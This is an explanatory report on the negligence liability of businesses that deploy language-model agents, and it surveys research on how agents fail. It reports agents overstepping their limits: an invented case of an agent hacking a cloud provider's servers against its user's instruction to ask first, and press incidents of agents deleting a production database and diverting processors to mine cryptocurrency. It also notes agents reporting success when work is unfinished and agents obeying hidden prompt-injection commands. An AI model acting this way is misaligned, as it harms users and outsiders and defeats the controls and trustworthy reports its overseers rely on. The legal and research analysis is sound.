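# Foreseeable failures of language-model agents and the liability of those who deploy them

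## What a deployer is and what a negligence claim must show

A language-model agent is a computer program that takes a goal from a person and works towards it in steps. It uses a large language model to choose each step, and tools such as search engines, databases or a web browser to carry it out. Businesses use agents to answer customers, write code, schedule work and buy goods. The deployer is the business or professional that uses an agent for its own purposes. An agent can cause losses, for example by promising a discount that does not exist or deleting the wrong records. Whether the deployer must pay for them depends mostly on two old bodies of law. Contract law applies if the deployer had an agreement with the person who suffered the loss, and negligence, the law of carelessness, applies if it did not.

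### How an agent works

There is no settled definition of an agent. CNIL's *Agentic AI* (2026), an explainer from the French data-protection regulator, notes that an OECD report of February 2026 lists around ten. UK AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, describes an agent as a system in which a base model reasons through a problem, plans, uses tools and executes tasks. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, uses the term for systems that work with little or no human oversight, though also for some that people partly supervise. A lawyer can use UK AISI's description to identify the parts that can fail, and Herbosch's to identify who was not supervising them.

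An agent's language model is trained on vast amounts of text and mostly produces text. The company that built the agent writes standing instructions for the model, the deployer may add its own, and the user types in the task. The agent's tools are usually ordinary software that runs a database query, sends an email or clicks a point on the screen when it receives the right command.

The program around the model joins these parts in a loop. The model receives the goal and writes a first step. If that step is a command to a tool, the program runs it and returns the result, which the model uses to choose the next step. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from a working group of Singapore lawyers and technology company staff convened by the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes this loop in a computer-use agent, which operates a screen much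 as a person would. The model interprets a screenshot of the browser and selects an action, such as a click at certain coordinates. Separate software performs the click, and a new screenshot shows its effect.

This loop lets an agent act on its errors. Suppose a model wrongly infers that a hotel guest has cancelled. A chatbot would give the clerk a wrong answer, which the clerk may notice, but an agent with permission to change the bookings would delete the booking. Its next step then starts from a database in which the booking is gone, so it may go on to release the room, refund the card and email the guest, each step sensible given the one before. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of the evidence on AI risks, finds that greater autonomy makes it harder for people to step in before a failure causes harm, and that no combination of current methods eliminates failures entirely,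 according to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

The damage a mistake can do depends largely on the agent's tools. An agent that can read the hotel's bookings but not change them cannot delete one, whatever the model writes. IMDA cites two incidents, reported in the press in spring 2026, in which agents had broader access. A coding agent deleted a company's production database despite safeguards, and another agent started diverting processors to mine cryptocurrency.

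Four kinds of failure matter most to a deployer:

- Hallucination: the model produces a false statement as if it were fact, such as a refund policy that the company never had.
- Overconfidence: the model is right less often than its confidence implies.
- Failure to ask: the instruction leaves open a choice on which the right action depends, and the agent picks one option without checking.
- Over-literal reading: the agent follows the words of an instruction against its evident purpose, as when "clear my calendar for Friday" ends with the cancellation of a surgery appointment.

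### Who stands behind an agent

Several companies are usually involved in one agent, and IMDA's working group used an invented case to distinguish their roles. A company, Y, offers the public a personal-assistant agent that can operate a browser. A customer, Alice, keeps her phone number and card details in a document on the servers of a cloud provider, Z, and gives the agent access to it. She tells the agent to ask her before any sensitive or high-impact step. She later instructs it to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. Z's service is down for maintenance, so the agent cannot open the document. In its written reasoning, the agent identifies hacking into Z's servers as a high-impact action, then notes that Alice is asleep and the class might soon be full. It hacks into the servers to get the data. Z suffers further downtime and loses money. The hack also makes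 other people's documents public, and some of those people have their identities stolen.

The developer in this story is the company that trained the model, and a tool provider supplied the software that executes the clicks. Y, the system provider, combined the two into an agent and supplied it to others. Alice is the user, and Z and the people whose data leaked are third parties. The story has no deployer. The group briefly considered treating Alice as the deployer because she set the agent's goals and limits, but kept her as a user. That fits the EU AI Act, which does not count people who use AI for personal, non-professional activities as deployers. If a concierge firm had licensed Y's agent to make bookings for its members, the firm would be the deployer and Alice would be a user of its service.

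A deployer sits in the middle of this chain and has only partial control. It cannot retrain the model or fix a flaw in the system provider's design, but according to IMDA it sets what data the agent can reach, whether the agent may read, write or delete, what further instructions it works under and how people oversee it. The errors that the group lists against deployers follow from those powers: using the agent for the wrong job, failing to test or monitor it periodically, and weak security. A deployer that commissions a custom system makes more decisions, and so can make more errors, than one that buys an off-the-shelf system.

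One company may hold several roles. A developer that sells a finished assistant to the public is also a system provider, and a retailer whose own engineers build its customer-service agent is both system provider and deployer. The labels also differ between sources. The English framework described in Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* runs from data providers and foundation model developers through application developers and hosting suppliers to users and affected third parties. It has no separate category for deployers, so a business that uses a ready-made agent would come under "users".

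Nobody can sue the agent itself, so a claim must name a human being or a company. Whittaker notes that an AI system is not a legal person under English law, and IMDA's group took the same view in Singapore. In law, an agent is a person whom someone else, the principal, authorises to act for them, so calling software an "agent" does not make it one in the legal sense.

### The five things a claimant must show

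Contract usually comes before negligence in deciding who bears a loss. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a statement of the English position, for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a body backed by the Ministry of Justice that explains how existing law applies to new technology. The taskforce expects contracts to allocate most losses among the companies in the chain, and negligence to provide the main framework where no contract does, according to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, which summarises the final text of July 2026. In the January draft, the taskforce thought that cases needing a negligence analysis might be rare in practice, according to HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability*. That may well be true between companies that negotiate their terms. But contract law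 doesn't help the people whose documents the agent exposed, because they had no agreement with Y or with the concierge firm, and ordinarily only the parties to a contract can enforce it.

A claimant in negligence must show all of the following:

1. Duty: the defendant owed the claimant a duty to take reasonable care.
2. Breach: the defendant fell below the standard of care, which is what a reasonable person in its position would have done.
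3. Factual cause: the harm would not have happened but for the breach.
4. Proximate cause, or remoteness in English and Singapore law: the harm is closely enough tied to the breach for the defendant to answer for it.
5. Damage: the claimant suffered a loss of a kind that negligence covers, and can prove its extent.

American lawyers often count four elements because they combine the two kinds of cause. Harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated it. Legal systems consider foreseeability at different points in a claim. Singapore courts consider it when they decide whether a duty exists and again when they assess remoteness. In the United States, the Third Restatement of Torts is a summary of the law that the American Law Institute adopted in 2010 and that courts may choose to follow. It removes foreseeability from duty and treats it as a factor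 in breach. It also replaces the term "proximate cause" with "scope of liability" (Steenson, 2023).

A claimant must show that a person or company was careless, and proof that the agent made a mistake is not enough. The concierge firm, for example, might have been careless in giving the agent a browser and members' card details, or in failing to test what the agent does when a website is down. IMDA's group accepted that in Alice's case every company might have taken reasonable care and the hack might still have happened. Z would then recover nothing in negligence and would need some form of strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness.

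A duty of care is easiest to establish for those who deal most directly with the injured person. In a UKJT example reported by A&O Shearman, a radiologist owes a patient a duty of care whether or not AI helps to read the scan. The developer of a narrow scan-reading tool may also owe a duty if it knew or should have known that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to spot. The developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty for uses it could not foresee. Liability for negligence is therefore more likely to fall on application developers and deployers, unless contracts shift the risk.

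It is harder to establish a duty of care to people outside the arrangement. IMDA's group agreed that harm to Z and the others was foreseeable, but doubted that Y's relationship with them was close enough for a duty, since such a duty would almost be one to the world at large. The opposing argument was that companies build agents for use at scale, and that people expect those companies to keep fixing faults after release. The UKJT's statement gives that argument some support, because it suggests that an application developer is more likely to have assumed a duty if it has released updates to address risks of harm.

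Herbosch argues that tort law, the law of civil wrongs, including negligence, needs targeted refinement for agents rather than an overhaul. The UKJT is similarly confident about the common law, as was a majority of IMDA's group for many kinds of case. The group worried more about evidence, because a claimant may have to work out which of several companies' components went wrong in a system that none of those companies fully understands.

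### When the loss is only money

A claimant can recover in negligence for personal injury or property damage far more readily than for pure economic loss, which is financial loss that does not result from damage to the claimant's person, property or other independent rights. Suppose a cold-storage firm carelessly sets up an agent, which switches off the wrong freezer and spoils a baker's stock. The baker has suffered property damage and can ordinarily also claim the lost profit on that stock, because it results from the damage. Suppose instead that the agent sends a false delivery notice that reaches a second baker, a stranger to the firm, who turns away a large order because of it. Even if the firm was just as careless and the loss just as large, the second baker will probably recover nothing in negligence, because the loss is purely economic.

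Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, traces the American rule through two cases. In *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), a dry dock negligently dropped a steamboat's propeller, and the people who had hired the boat from its owner lost the use of it. The Supreme Court held that they could not recover from the dock. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants negligently prepared an audit report, and a lender that relied on it to give their client credit lost its money. New York's highest court held that the accountants were not liable to the lender in negligence. The rule does not apply where the two sides have a "special relationship", which can come from a contract, the defendant's invitation to rely on what it said, or some other dealing between them.

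English law has a similar rule. A claimant with a purely economic loss must show a special relationship in which the defendant assumed responsibility towards them. HSF Kramer report that the UKJT expected this issue to arise when professionals use AI in their work and when chatbots make false statements. One reason for the restriction is that a false figure can reach any number of people, whereas a falling crate can hit only those under it. A&O Shearman point out that English courts are very reluctant to find a duty to an indeterminate class of people.

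This rule matters more for agents than for cars or machinery because agents act mostly in databases, inboxes and payment systems. Herbosch notes that much of the writing on AI liability concentrates on physical harm, although such cases are a small fraction of AI's applications. In one of IMDA's two incidents a company lost its data, and in the other computing power was diverted; neither involved bodily injury. (Whether a wiped database counts as damaged property is debatable.) In Alice's case, the identity-theft victims lost money, and they would have to overcome this rule before they could recover it from Y in negligence. A deployer's customers are better placed, because they usually have a contract with it or have relied on information that it invited them to use.

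The rule can also protect conduct that most people would want to create liability. Ramakrishnan imagines a user telling a model to keep an online business profitable, and the model defrauding an innocent person to do it. Even if the developer was careless in releasing the model, the victim has no negligence claim against it under the orthodox rule. Ramakrishnan compares this to a case in which a famous stock trader's parrot escapes and starts making plausible remarks about the markets. Anyone who loses money buying shares on the parrot's word has no claim against the trader, and existing doctrine provides no way to distinguish the two cases.

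Ramakrishnan's article proposes that courts require developers to take care not to release agents whose behaviour would be an intentional tort or a crime if a comparable human did it, with perhaps more limited duties for others in the supply chain. It is deliberately narrow, because a general duty not to cause economic loss would cover far too much, and even a duty not to enable fraud would expose a programming teacher to liability if a pupil turned to crime. The proposal would not change a deployer's liability for most everyday failures. An employee who honestly misquotes a price or misreads an order commits no fraud, so an agent that made the same mistake would fall outside the new duty. A stranger who lost only money through that mistake would still need a special relationship with the deployer to claim in negligence.

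## Listing the ways agents fail

A deployer can't guard against a failure it hasn't thought of, so its work before launch starts with a list of the ways the agent could go wrong. For each failure, the list should give the early sign staff would see, the harm that would follow, and the company best able to prevent it. Evidence for the list comes from studies in which researchers read records of agents at work, reports of incidents at other businesses, and the deployer's own trial runs.

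### The Berkeley taxonomy

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), based mainly at the University of California, Berkeley, drew up a list of failures that several later studies build on. They studied systems in which several agents share a task, for instance with one writing a program and another reviewing it. Six experts, starting without any categories, read 150 traces (full records of what the agents wrote and did) and noted every failure they saw. A trace averaged more than 15,000 lines, and each expert spent over 20 hours on the work. The experts grouped and named the failures, and stopped when further traces produced no new kinds.

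Three annotators then tested whether different people would apply the definitions the same way. In each of three rounds, they separately labelled five traces, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. Their agreement reached 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. It was 0.79 on two systems that had not been used to draft the definitions. These scores are high, but they come from few traces and from people who had discussed the definitions at length.

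OpenAI's o1 model labelled the full collection of 1,642 traces from seven systems. Its labels matched the experts' 94% of the time, which sounds better than it is, because most failures are absent from most traces. It found 77% of the failures that the experts had marked. The result was fourteen kinds of failure in three groups:

- System design (44% of failures): repeating steps (15.7%), not recognising when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task's requirements (11.8%), losing the conversation history (2.8%) and disobeying the agent's assigned role (1.5%).
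- Misalignment between agents (32%): acting against the agent's own stated reasoning (13.2%), drifting from the task (7.4%), failing to ask for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%) and withholding information (0.85%).
- Verification (24%): checking wrongly (9.1%), checking incompletely or not at all (8.2%) and stopping too early (6.2%).

The percentages are shares of all the failures found, not of all runs. The proportion of runs that failed ranged from 41% to 86.7%, depending on the system.

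The two kinds of poor checking together account for 17.3% of failures. In one case, a system called ChatDev wrote an unusable chess program, and its reviewing agents passed it because the code compiled, without checking it against the rules of chess. When the researchers added a check against the purpose of the task, ChatDev's success rate rose by 15.6% with the same underlying model. This suggests that deployers can prevent some failures without waiting for a better model.

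A hotel can learn little about its booking agent from the percentages. Most of the traces came from programming and mathematics, and the models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-Coder and CodeLlama) were all old by late 2026. The mix of failures also depended on the system. AppWorld, which simulates services such as email and shopping, often stopped too early, while OpenManus tended to repeat steps. A deployer with a single agent can drop the entries on withholding information from other agents and ignoring their input. It should keep the entries on failing to ask for clarification and acting against stated reasoning, since any agent can do either, whatever group the taxonomy puts them in. It also has to add hallucination, which Cemri and colleagues set aside because they were looking for failures that better system design could reduce.

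### Whether newer models fail in the same ways

In *TRACE*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues examined about 10,000 runs by seven models on four benchmarks. The models included GPT-5.4 Mini and Kimi-K2.5, both newer than any model in the Berkeley study. They sorted the failures into action–plan, monitoring and outcome evaluation failures, and found that certain patterns recurred across benchmarks and model families. They traced these patterns to weaknesses in skills such as tracking the current state, following policy and self-correction.

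Those groups roughly fit the Berkeley list. An agent that disobeys the task or acts against its own reasoning has a problem with planning and action. One that repeats steps or loses the history has stopped monitoring where it is in the task, and one that accepts a broken chess program has misjudged the outcome. This fit is reasonable evidence that the categories still apply as models change. It is weaker evidence of how common each failure now is in the strongest models, which *TRACE* did not test.

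Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, took a wider view. The three Oxford researchers collected more than sixty named types of error from 27 papers and grouped them into six clusters:

- wrong or badly specified tool calls
- plans that break one requirement while meeting another
- decline over long tasks
- poor coordination between agents
- unsafe action, whether on vague instructions or on malicious ones
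- benchmarks that do not measure what they claim to

Malicious instructions are a useful addition to the Berkeley list. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides a command in an email or web page that the agent reads. In one study that the Oxford group reviewed, a GPT-4 agent obeyed such commands in about 24% of 1,054 test cases, and in about 47% when they were worded more forcefully. Models with safety training did considerably better. The benchmark problem also affects deployers, because a supplier's headline score may be inflated. After researchers corrected one coding benchmark for leaked solutions and weak tests, an agent's success rate fell from about 12.5% to about 4%.

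Agents have clearly improved at choosing a tool for a single request, at short web tasks and at narrow coding jobs. Albayaydh and colleagues found less progress on tasks that are long or have many requirements that must be met together. Much of their evidence comes from GPT-4 and its contemporaries, so the failure rates they report describe those models better than they predict how newer ones will perform.

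These lists also overlap partly because researchers borrow each other's labels, so the agreement is less impressive than it looks. The Berkeley taxonomy is one of the 27 papers in the Oxford synthesis. *Diagnosing with Insights* (September 2026) again lists loops, premature stopping and actions that contradict the agent's reasoning, but its taxonomy draws partly on Berkeley's.

Researchers still find the Berkeley categories of failure in newer models. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied them to runs by models including Gemini-3-Flash, and found that failures of verification strongly predicted failure of the whole task, but repetition did not. Repetition appeared in 71% of Gemini-3-Flash's successful runs and 59% of its failed ones, perhaps because going back over a step is a normal part of exploring a problem. A deployer that raised an alarm at every repeated step would mostly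 interrupt good work.

### Incidents and trial runs

Benchmarks rarely include the mistakes specific to a particular trade, and incident databases help fill that gap. The OECD's AI incident monitor has an entry, *German Court Holds Doctors Liable for AI Chatbot's False Medical Claims*, about a clinic whose website chatbot falsely said that its doctors held specialist titles. A consumer protection group sued, and the court banned the statements. The entry lists the industry, the people affected, the types of harm and the business function, which was customer service. Another clinic could read it and add "overstates our staff's qualifications" to its own list of failures, an item it would be unlikely to find in a study of coding agents.

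This kind of database can't supply failure rates, because it doesn't record how many conversations went well. Its coverage also depends on which incidents reached the press or a court. The summary in the OECD entry is AI-generated, and the OECD warns that the information does not represent its official views, so a careful deployer would go on to read the news reports and the judgment.

Trial runs show how the agent behaves with the deployer's own tools, data and instructions. *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) argues that failures within one fixed system often recur and are limited in kind. Testing the agent on a few dozen realistic jobs before launch may therefore reveal most of the common failures. Finding the rare ones will take many more jobs, and changing the model or tools may introduce new ones.

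Staff need to read the whole record of a trial run, even if the run ended well. *TRAIL* (2025) found 841 errors in 148 agent traces, or 5.7 per trace, and a pass-or-fail result would hide nearly all of that detail. *AgentRx* (2026), a method for diagnosing failed runs, offers questions that a non-specialist can use. Did the agent skip a confirmation that the policy required? Did it pursue a different goal from the user's? Did it go ahead without information it should have asked for? Was the request impossible with the tools it had?

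A hotel might begin by listing the steps of a cancellation: find the guest, read the booking terms, cancel, refund and send an email. Next to each step, staff write what the agent can change and what would happen if it changed the wrong thing. They then go through the published categories of failure and ask what each would look like at the hotel. "Checks incompletely" becomes "refunds the card without confirming that the booking was refundable", which is specific enough to test.

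### How small errors add up

Suppose the hotel's agent takes 50 steps to rearrange a group booking, gets each step right 99% of the time, and spoils the job if it gets any step wrong. Suppose also that the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake at one step makes a mistake at another neither more nor less likely. The chance of a clean run is the success rate per step, p, multiplied by itself once for each of the n steps, or pⁿ:

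- At 99% per step, 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61, so about 61% of jobs succeed.
- At 99.9% per step, 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95, so about 95% succeed.

In 1,000 such jobs, the less reliable agent would fail about 395 and the more reliable one about 49. A supplier's claim of "99% accuracy" therefore means little unless the deployer knows whether it refers to steps or whole jobs.

Real agents break the assumptions in several ways. They repair some of their errors. For example, an agent may correct a badly formed command after a database rejects it. *Aegis* (2025), an analysis of 142 failed runs, does not count such errors as failures if they leave the outcome unaffected. If the hotel's agent repaired 80% of its errors, only 0.2% of steps would leave an unrepaired error, and about 90% of the 50-step jobs would succeed.

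Errors also cluster. The agent might be faultless except on bookings with a deposit in a foreign currency, which make up a tenth of the jobs, and get 10% of steps wrong on those. Its average accuracy would still be 99% per step, and about 90% of all jobs would succeed instead of 61%, but nearly every foreign-currency booking would fail. Retrying those bookings wouldn't help much, and neither would using a second agent built on the same model if it had the same weakness.

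On long runs, the success rate can instead be lower than the formula predicts. Albayaydh and colleagues describe a "no-recovery bottleneck", in which an agent builds on an early mistake that it can't detect or undo, and they suggest that this makes success fall faster than a constant error rate predicts. Because the formula already treats every error as fatal, the error rate per step must also rise during the run for this to happen. One study they cite provides some evidence that it does. Web agents that completed 40–50% of short tasks completed fewer than 10% when the same tasks came after a long history of earlier actions, because they lost track of the goal and got stuck in loops. If the hotel's agent were right 99% of the time for 25 steps and 97% for the next 25, only about 36% of jobs would succeed.

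The formula is most useful for working out how reliable each step would have to be. To measure how reliable the agent is, the deployer has to count how many whole jobs fail. If 150 representative jobs produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 2%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a hotel group with 10,000 such jobs a year could expect about 200 failures.

### What a time horizon leaves out

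One widely quoted measure, the time horizon, does cover whole jobs. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Its researchers timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, gave the same tasks to models, and estimated the length of task at which each model succeeds half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs, however long the agent takes. Cotra reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, was about 12 hours.

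That is a remarkable level of ability, but the model fails as often as it succeeds on tasks of that length, and a business can rarely delegate on those terms. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives an 80% horizon, which can be far shorter. The forum user tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, relayed METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%.

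One failure in five would still be too many for refunds or medical appointments. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, and extending GPT-5's curve to 99% success would give tasks that take people about half a minute. That figure is only a rough illustration, because a smooth curve is a poor guide to reliability on such short tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks which take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks which take them 2 minutes.

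The time horizon estimates are also uncertain. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error in the human task times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

A deployer's tasks may also be nothing like METR's. METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, such as clicking through a booking website, partly because models saw the screen poorly. Models are also weaker at tasks where success is a matter of judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations in METR's November tests, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*,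 compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures for real work inside two AI companies. At 80% success, the extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Differences between the tasks could explain much of that gap, but a deployer's tasks will also differ from those in the benchmarks.

A time horizon also leaves out the damage done in failed runs. An agent that reports that it can't finish a task gets the same score as one that fails by deleting the production database. Whether a task is safe to delegate depends heavily on which kind of failure is likely and whether anyone can reverse it.

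The trend in horizons is still useful for deciding when to revise the list. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* put the doubling time at about seven months. Newsroom America's more recent account of METR's plot gives four months, which would mean an eightfold rise in a year. ErnestScribbler found the doubling time much more robust than the horizons. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models are still getting better quickly at work relevant to AI research. A year-old list may exaggerate some failures, and it may miss others because staff will have started to give the agent longer jobs and more access.

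### A working list

The company that controls the part where a failure starts is usually best placed to prevent it. The developer controls the model, the system provider controls the loop and tools, and the deployer controls the permissions and instructions. The deployer also knows best what a correct result looks like in its own business.

| Failure | Early sign | Typical harm | Best placed to prevent it |
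|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The answer gives a price, policy or record that appears in no document or tool result | A customer relies on a false statement and loses money | Deployer, by supplying correct information and testing answers against it |
| Overconfidence | Right and wrong answers in trials sound equally sure | Staff stop checking, and errors get through | Developer, through training and testing |
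| Failure to ask | The agent fills in a missing date, amount or name | Wrong booking, payment or recipient | System provider, by making the agent stop when a required detail is missing |
| Over-literal reading | The action fits the words of the request but affects far more than a member of staff would expect | Cancelled appointments or deleted records | Deployer, by stating the purpose and the exceptions |
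| Disobeying the task or skipping a step | The log lacks a confirmation that the policy requires | Unauthorised refund or disclosure | System provider, by enforcing the step in ordinary software |
| Wrong tool call, or action against stated reasoning | The reasoning names one record and the command changes another | Damage to the wrong customer's account | System provider, by validating commands |
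| Repeating steps or not stopping | The same call recurs and returns nothing new | Duplicate orders or emails, and wasted spending | System provider, by limiting repeated calls |
| Stopping too early | The agent reports success while items remain open | Missed deadlines and half-changed records | System provider, by testing for completion |
| Losing track in a long run | The agent rereads files and retries commands that have already failed | Work towards the wrong goal | System provider, by managing what the model keeps in view |
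| Poor checking | The check covers form only, such as whether code compiles | A defective result reaches a customer | Deployer, by defining what a correct result is |
| Obeying hidden commands | An action traces back to an email or web page instead of the user | Fraud or leaked data | System provider, by separating outside content from instructions |
| Acting beyond the task | The agent seeks data or access that the job does not need | Lost data, or damage to outsiders | Deployer, by restricting permissions |

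## Invented facts and misplaced confidence

Hallucination and overconfidence come first on that list, and they do the most damage when they occur together. If a hotel's agent invents a refund policy and states it as fact, a guest has no reason to check with staff, as they would if the agent had marked it as a guess. The Berkeley researchers left hallucination out of their taxonomy, so the evidence on it comes from other work, most of it on chatbots answering single questions.

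*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, an open model, gave a different wrong date each of the three times it was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday, although it was told to answer only if it knew. The researchers, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argue that such answers arise because training on text leaves gaps in what a model has learned, and the tests that developers use afterwards reward it for filling those gaps with guesses.

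### How training produces false statements

A developer first trains a model to predict the next word in a large collection of text, a stage called pretraining. This produces a base model, which assigns a probability to every possible piece of text. In post-training, the developer adjusts the base model to follow instructions and avoid falsehoods.

Kalai and colleagues show that a base model will make errors even if its training text contains none. Their argument links generating statements to classifying them as valid or false:

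1. Take all the plausible statements on a subject and divide them into V valid statements and E errors.
2. Make a test in which half the items are valid statements from the training text and half are errors picked at random.
3. Use the base model to classify each item. It counts as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, and as an error otherwise.
4. Compare how often these classifications are wrong with how often the model generates an error.

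The result is a minimum error rate for the text that the model generates:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

V/E is usually small, because there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it classes as valid and their actual share of the training text. Pretraining tends to make δ small. If it were large, the model could predict text better by scaling those probabilities up or down, and training tends to find such simple improvements.

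The factor of 2 comes from the design of the test. Each error makes up only 1/(2E) of the test, but a model that classes it as valid generates it with a probability above 1/E, which is at least twice its share of the test. When the model classes a true statement as an error, it gives that statement too little probability, and most of the remainder goes to false statements because there are so many of them.

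Suppose a model has learned nothing about a person's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model classes them all as errors. It misclassifies only the true date, but that date makes up half the test, so the misclassification rate is 50%. With δ at zero, the formula gives an error rate of at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, the same as for a blind guess among 365 dates.

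A model can learn spelling and grammar from many examples because they follow patterns, but it can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. For arbitrary facts like birthdays, a base model's error rate should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

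The count of facts seen once matters because it indicates how many facts the model has never seen. The idea comes from Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher logs 100 birds and 20 of them belong to species logged only once, there is about a 20% chance that the next bird will be a new species. The full bound subtracts small corrections from the share seen once, sr:

error rate ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

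N is the number of training examples. With 100 million examples, 364 possible wrong dates and δ at zero, the corrections come to about two percentage points, so 20% becomes 18%. The bound holds with at least 99% probability in a simplified setting, where each fact has one correct answer and can be written in only one way.

Most facts specific to a deployer are arbitrary in this sense. A hotel's refund deadline appears in few public documents, and a guest's booking number should appear in none. A model can therefore write fluently about hotels in general and still get the details of a particular hotel wrong.

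Models are less likely to invent facts that appear often in training, but they still sometimes do. A later paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), notes that models rarely get country capitals wrong, as the theory predicts. References to books and articles also tend to appear many times, yet models have often invented them, and courts have sanctioned lawyers for filing invented cases. The paper suggests that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. The theory gives only a minimum error rate, so these extra errors don't contradict it. Other causes of error include falsehoods in the training text, questions unlike those in training, and problems too hard to compute.

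In *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*, Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026) offer a rival account in which the point where fabrication begins can be calculated in advance. They reduce a language model to a single "attention head", the component that weighs earlier words when choosing the next, and simulate the drafting of a legal brief. The model produces two pieces of neutral fact, then six of correct legal analysis, then an invented case. The unsettled legal question in the prompt gradually pulls the output towards fabrication.

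This simulation shows that such a switch is possible, but it's weak evidence about real models. The researchers chose the numbers that represent each kind of content, and a real model has many attention heads and layers. Still, they rightly warn that a lawyer who finds the opening paragraphs accurate may stop checking, so spot checks should cover the whole document.

### How testing rewards guessing

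Post-training has reduced hallucination and could teach a model to admit ignorance. But developers compare models on benchmarks, and most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A guess with even a small chance of being right therefore scores better on average than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks in 2025 and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining, while the tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit.

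On SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three-quarters wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, but o4-mini still scored slightly higher on accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly.

The researchers propose adding a confidence threshold, t, to the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses t/(1−t), and abstaining earns 0. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The 2025 paper prints 2 here, which doesn't match its own formula.) For a model that is 60% confident, answering is then worth

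0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6

and the model does better to abstain. Under ordinary grading, the same answer is worth 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 0 = +0.6, and the model does better to guess. In general, if p is the chance of being right, the expected score is p − (1−p) × t/(1−t), which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t.

A deployer can use the same sum to decide when its agent should answer. Suppose a correct reply about refunds saves a hotel £5 of staff time and a wrong one costs it £95. The penalty is 19 times the reward, so the agent should answer only when it is more than 95% likely to be right. For questions about breakfast hours, where a mistake might cost only £5, the threshold would be 50%.

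### Measuring confidence

These thresholds work only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its answers are right as often as its confidence implies. About 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct, just as it should rain on about 80% of the days for which a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain.

To measure calibration, a deployer can ask the model for a percentage with each answer, mark the answers, and group them by stated confidence. The figures below are invented for illustration:

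| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 110 | 55% | 5 points |
| 80% | 300 | 210 | 70% | 10 points |
| 95% | 500 | 400 | 80% | 15 points |

The expected calibration error, which is the average gap weighted by the number of answers in each row, is 11.5 points. The gap in the first row could be due to chance, since accuracy measured on 200 answers has a margin of error of about seven points. The gap in the last row is too large to be due to chance, and it matters most because staff are least likely to check an answer given with 95% confidence.

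Overconfidence can make a sensible rule harmful. With a threshold of 75%, this model would answer whenever it stated 80% confidence, for an apparent average value of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2 per answer. Its true accuracy in that row is 70%, so the actual average value is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2.

A model's confidence scores can be well calibrated and still be of little use. If it gave every answer 72% confidence and got 72% right, its calibration would be perfect, but staff could not use the scores to tell which answers to check. Calibrated scores help a deployer only if they are high for some answers and low for others.

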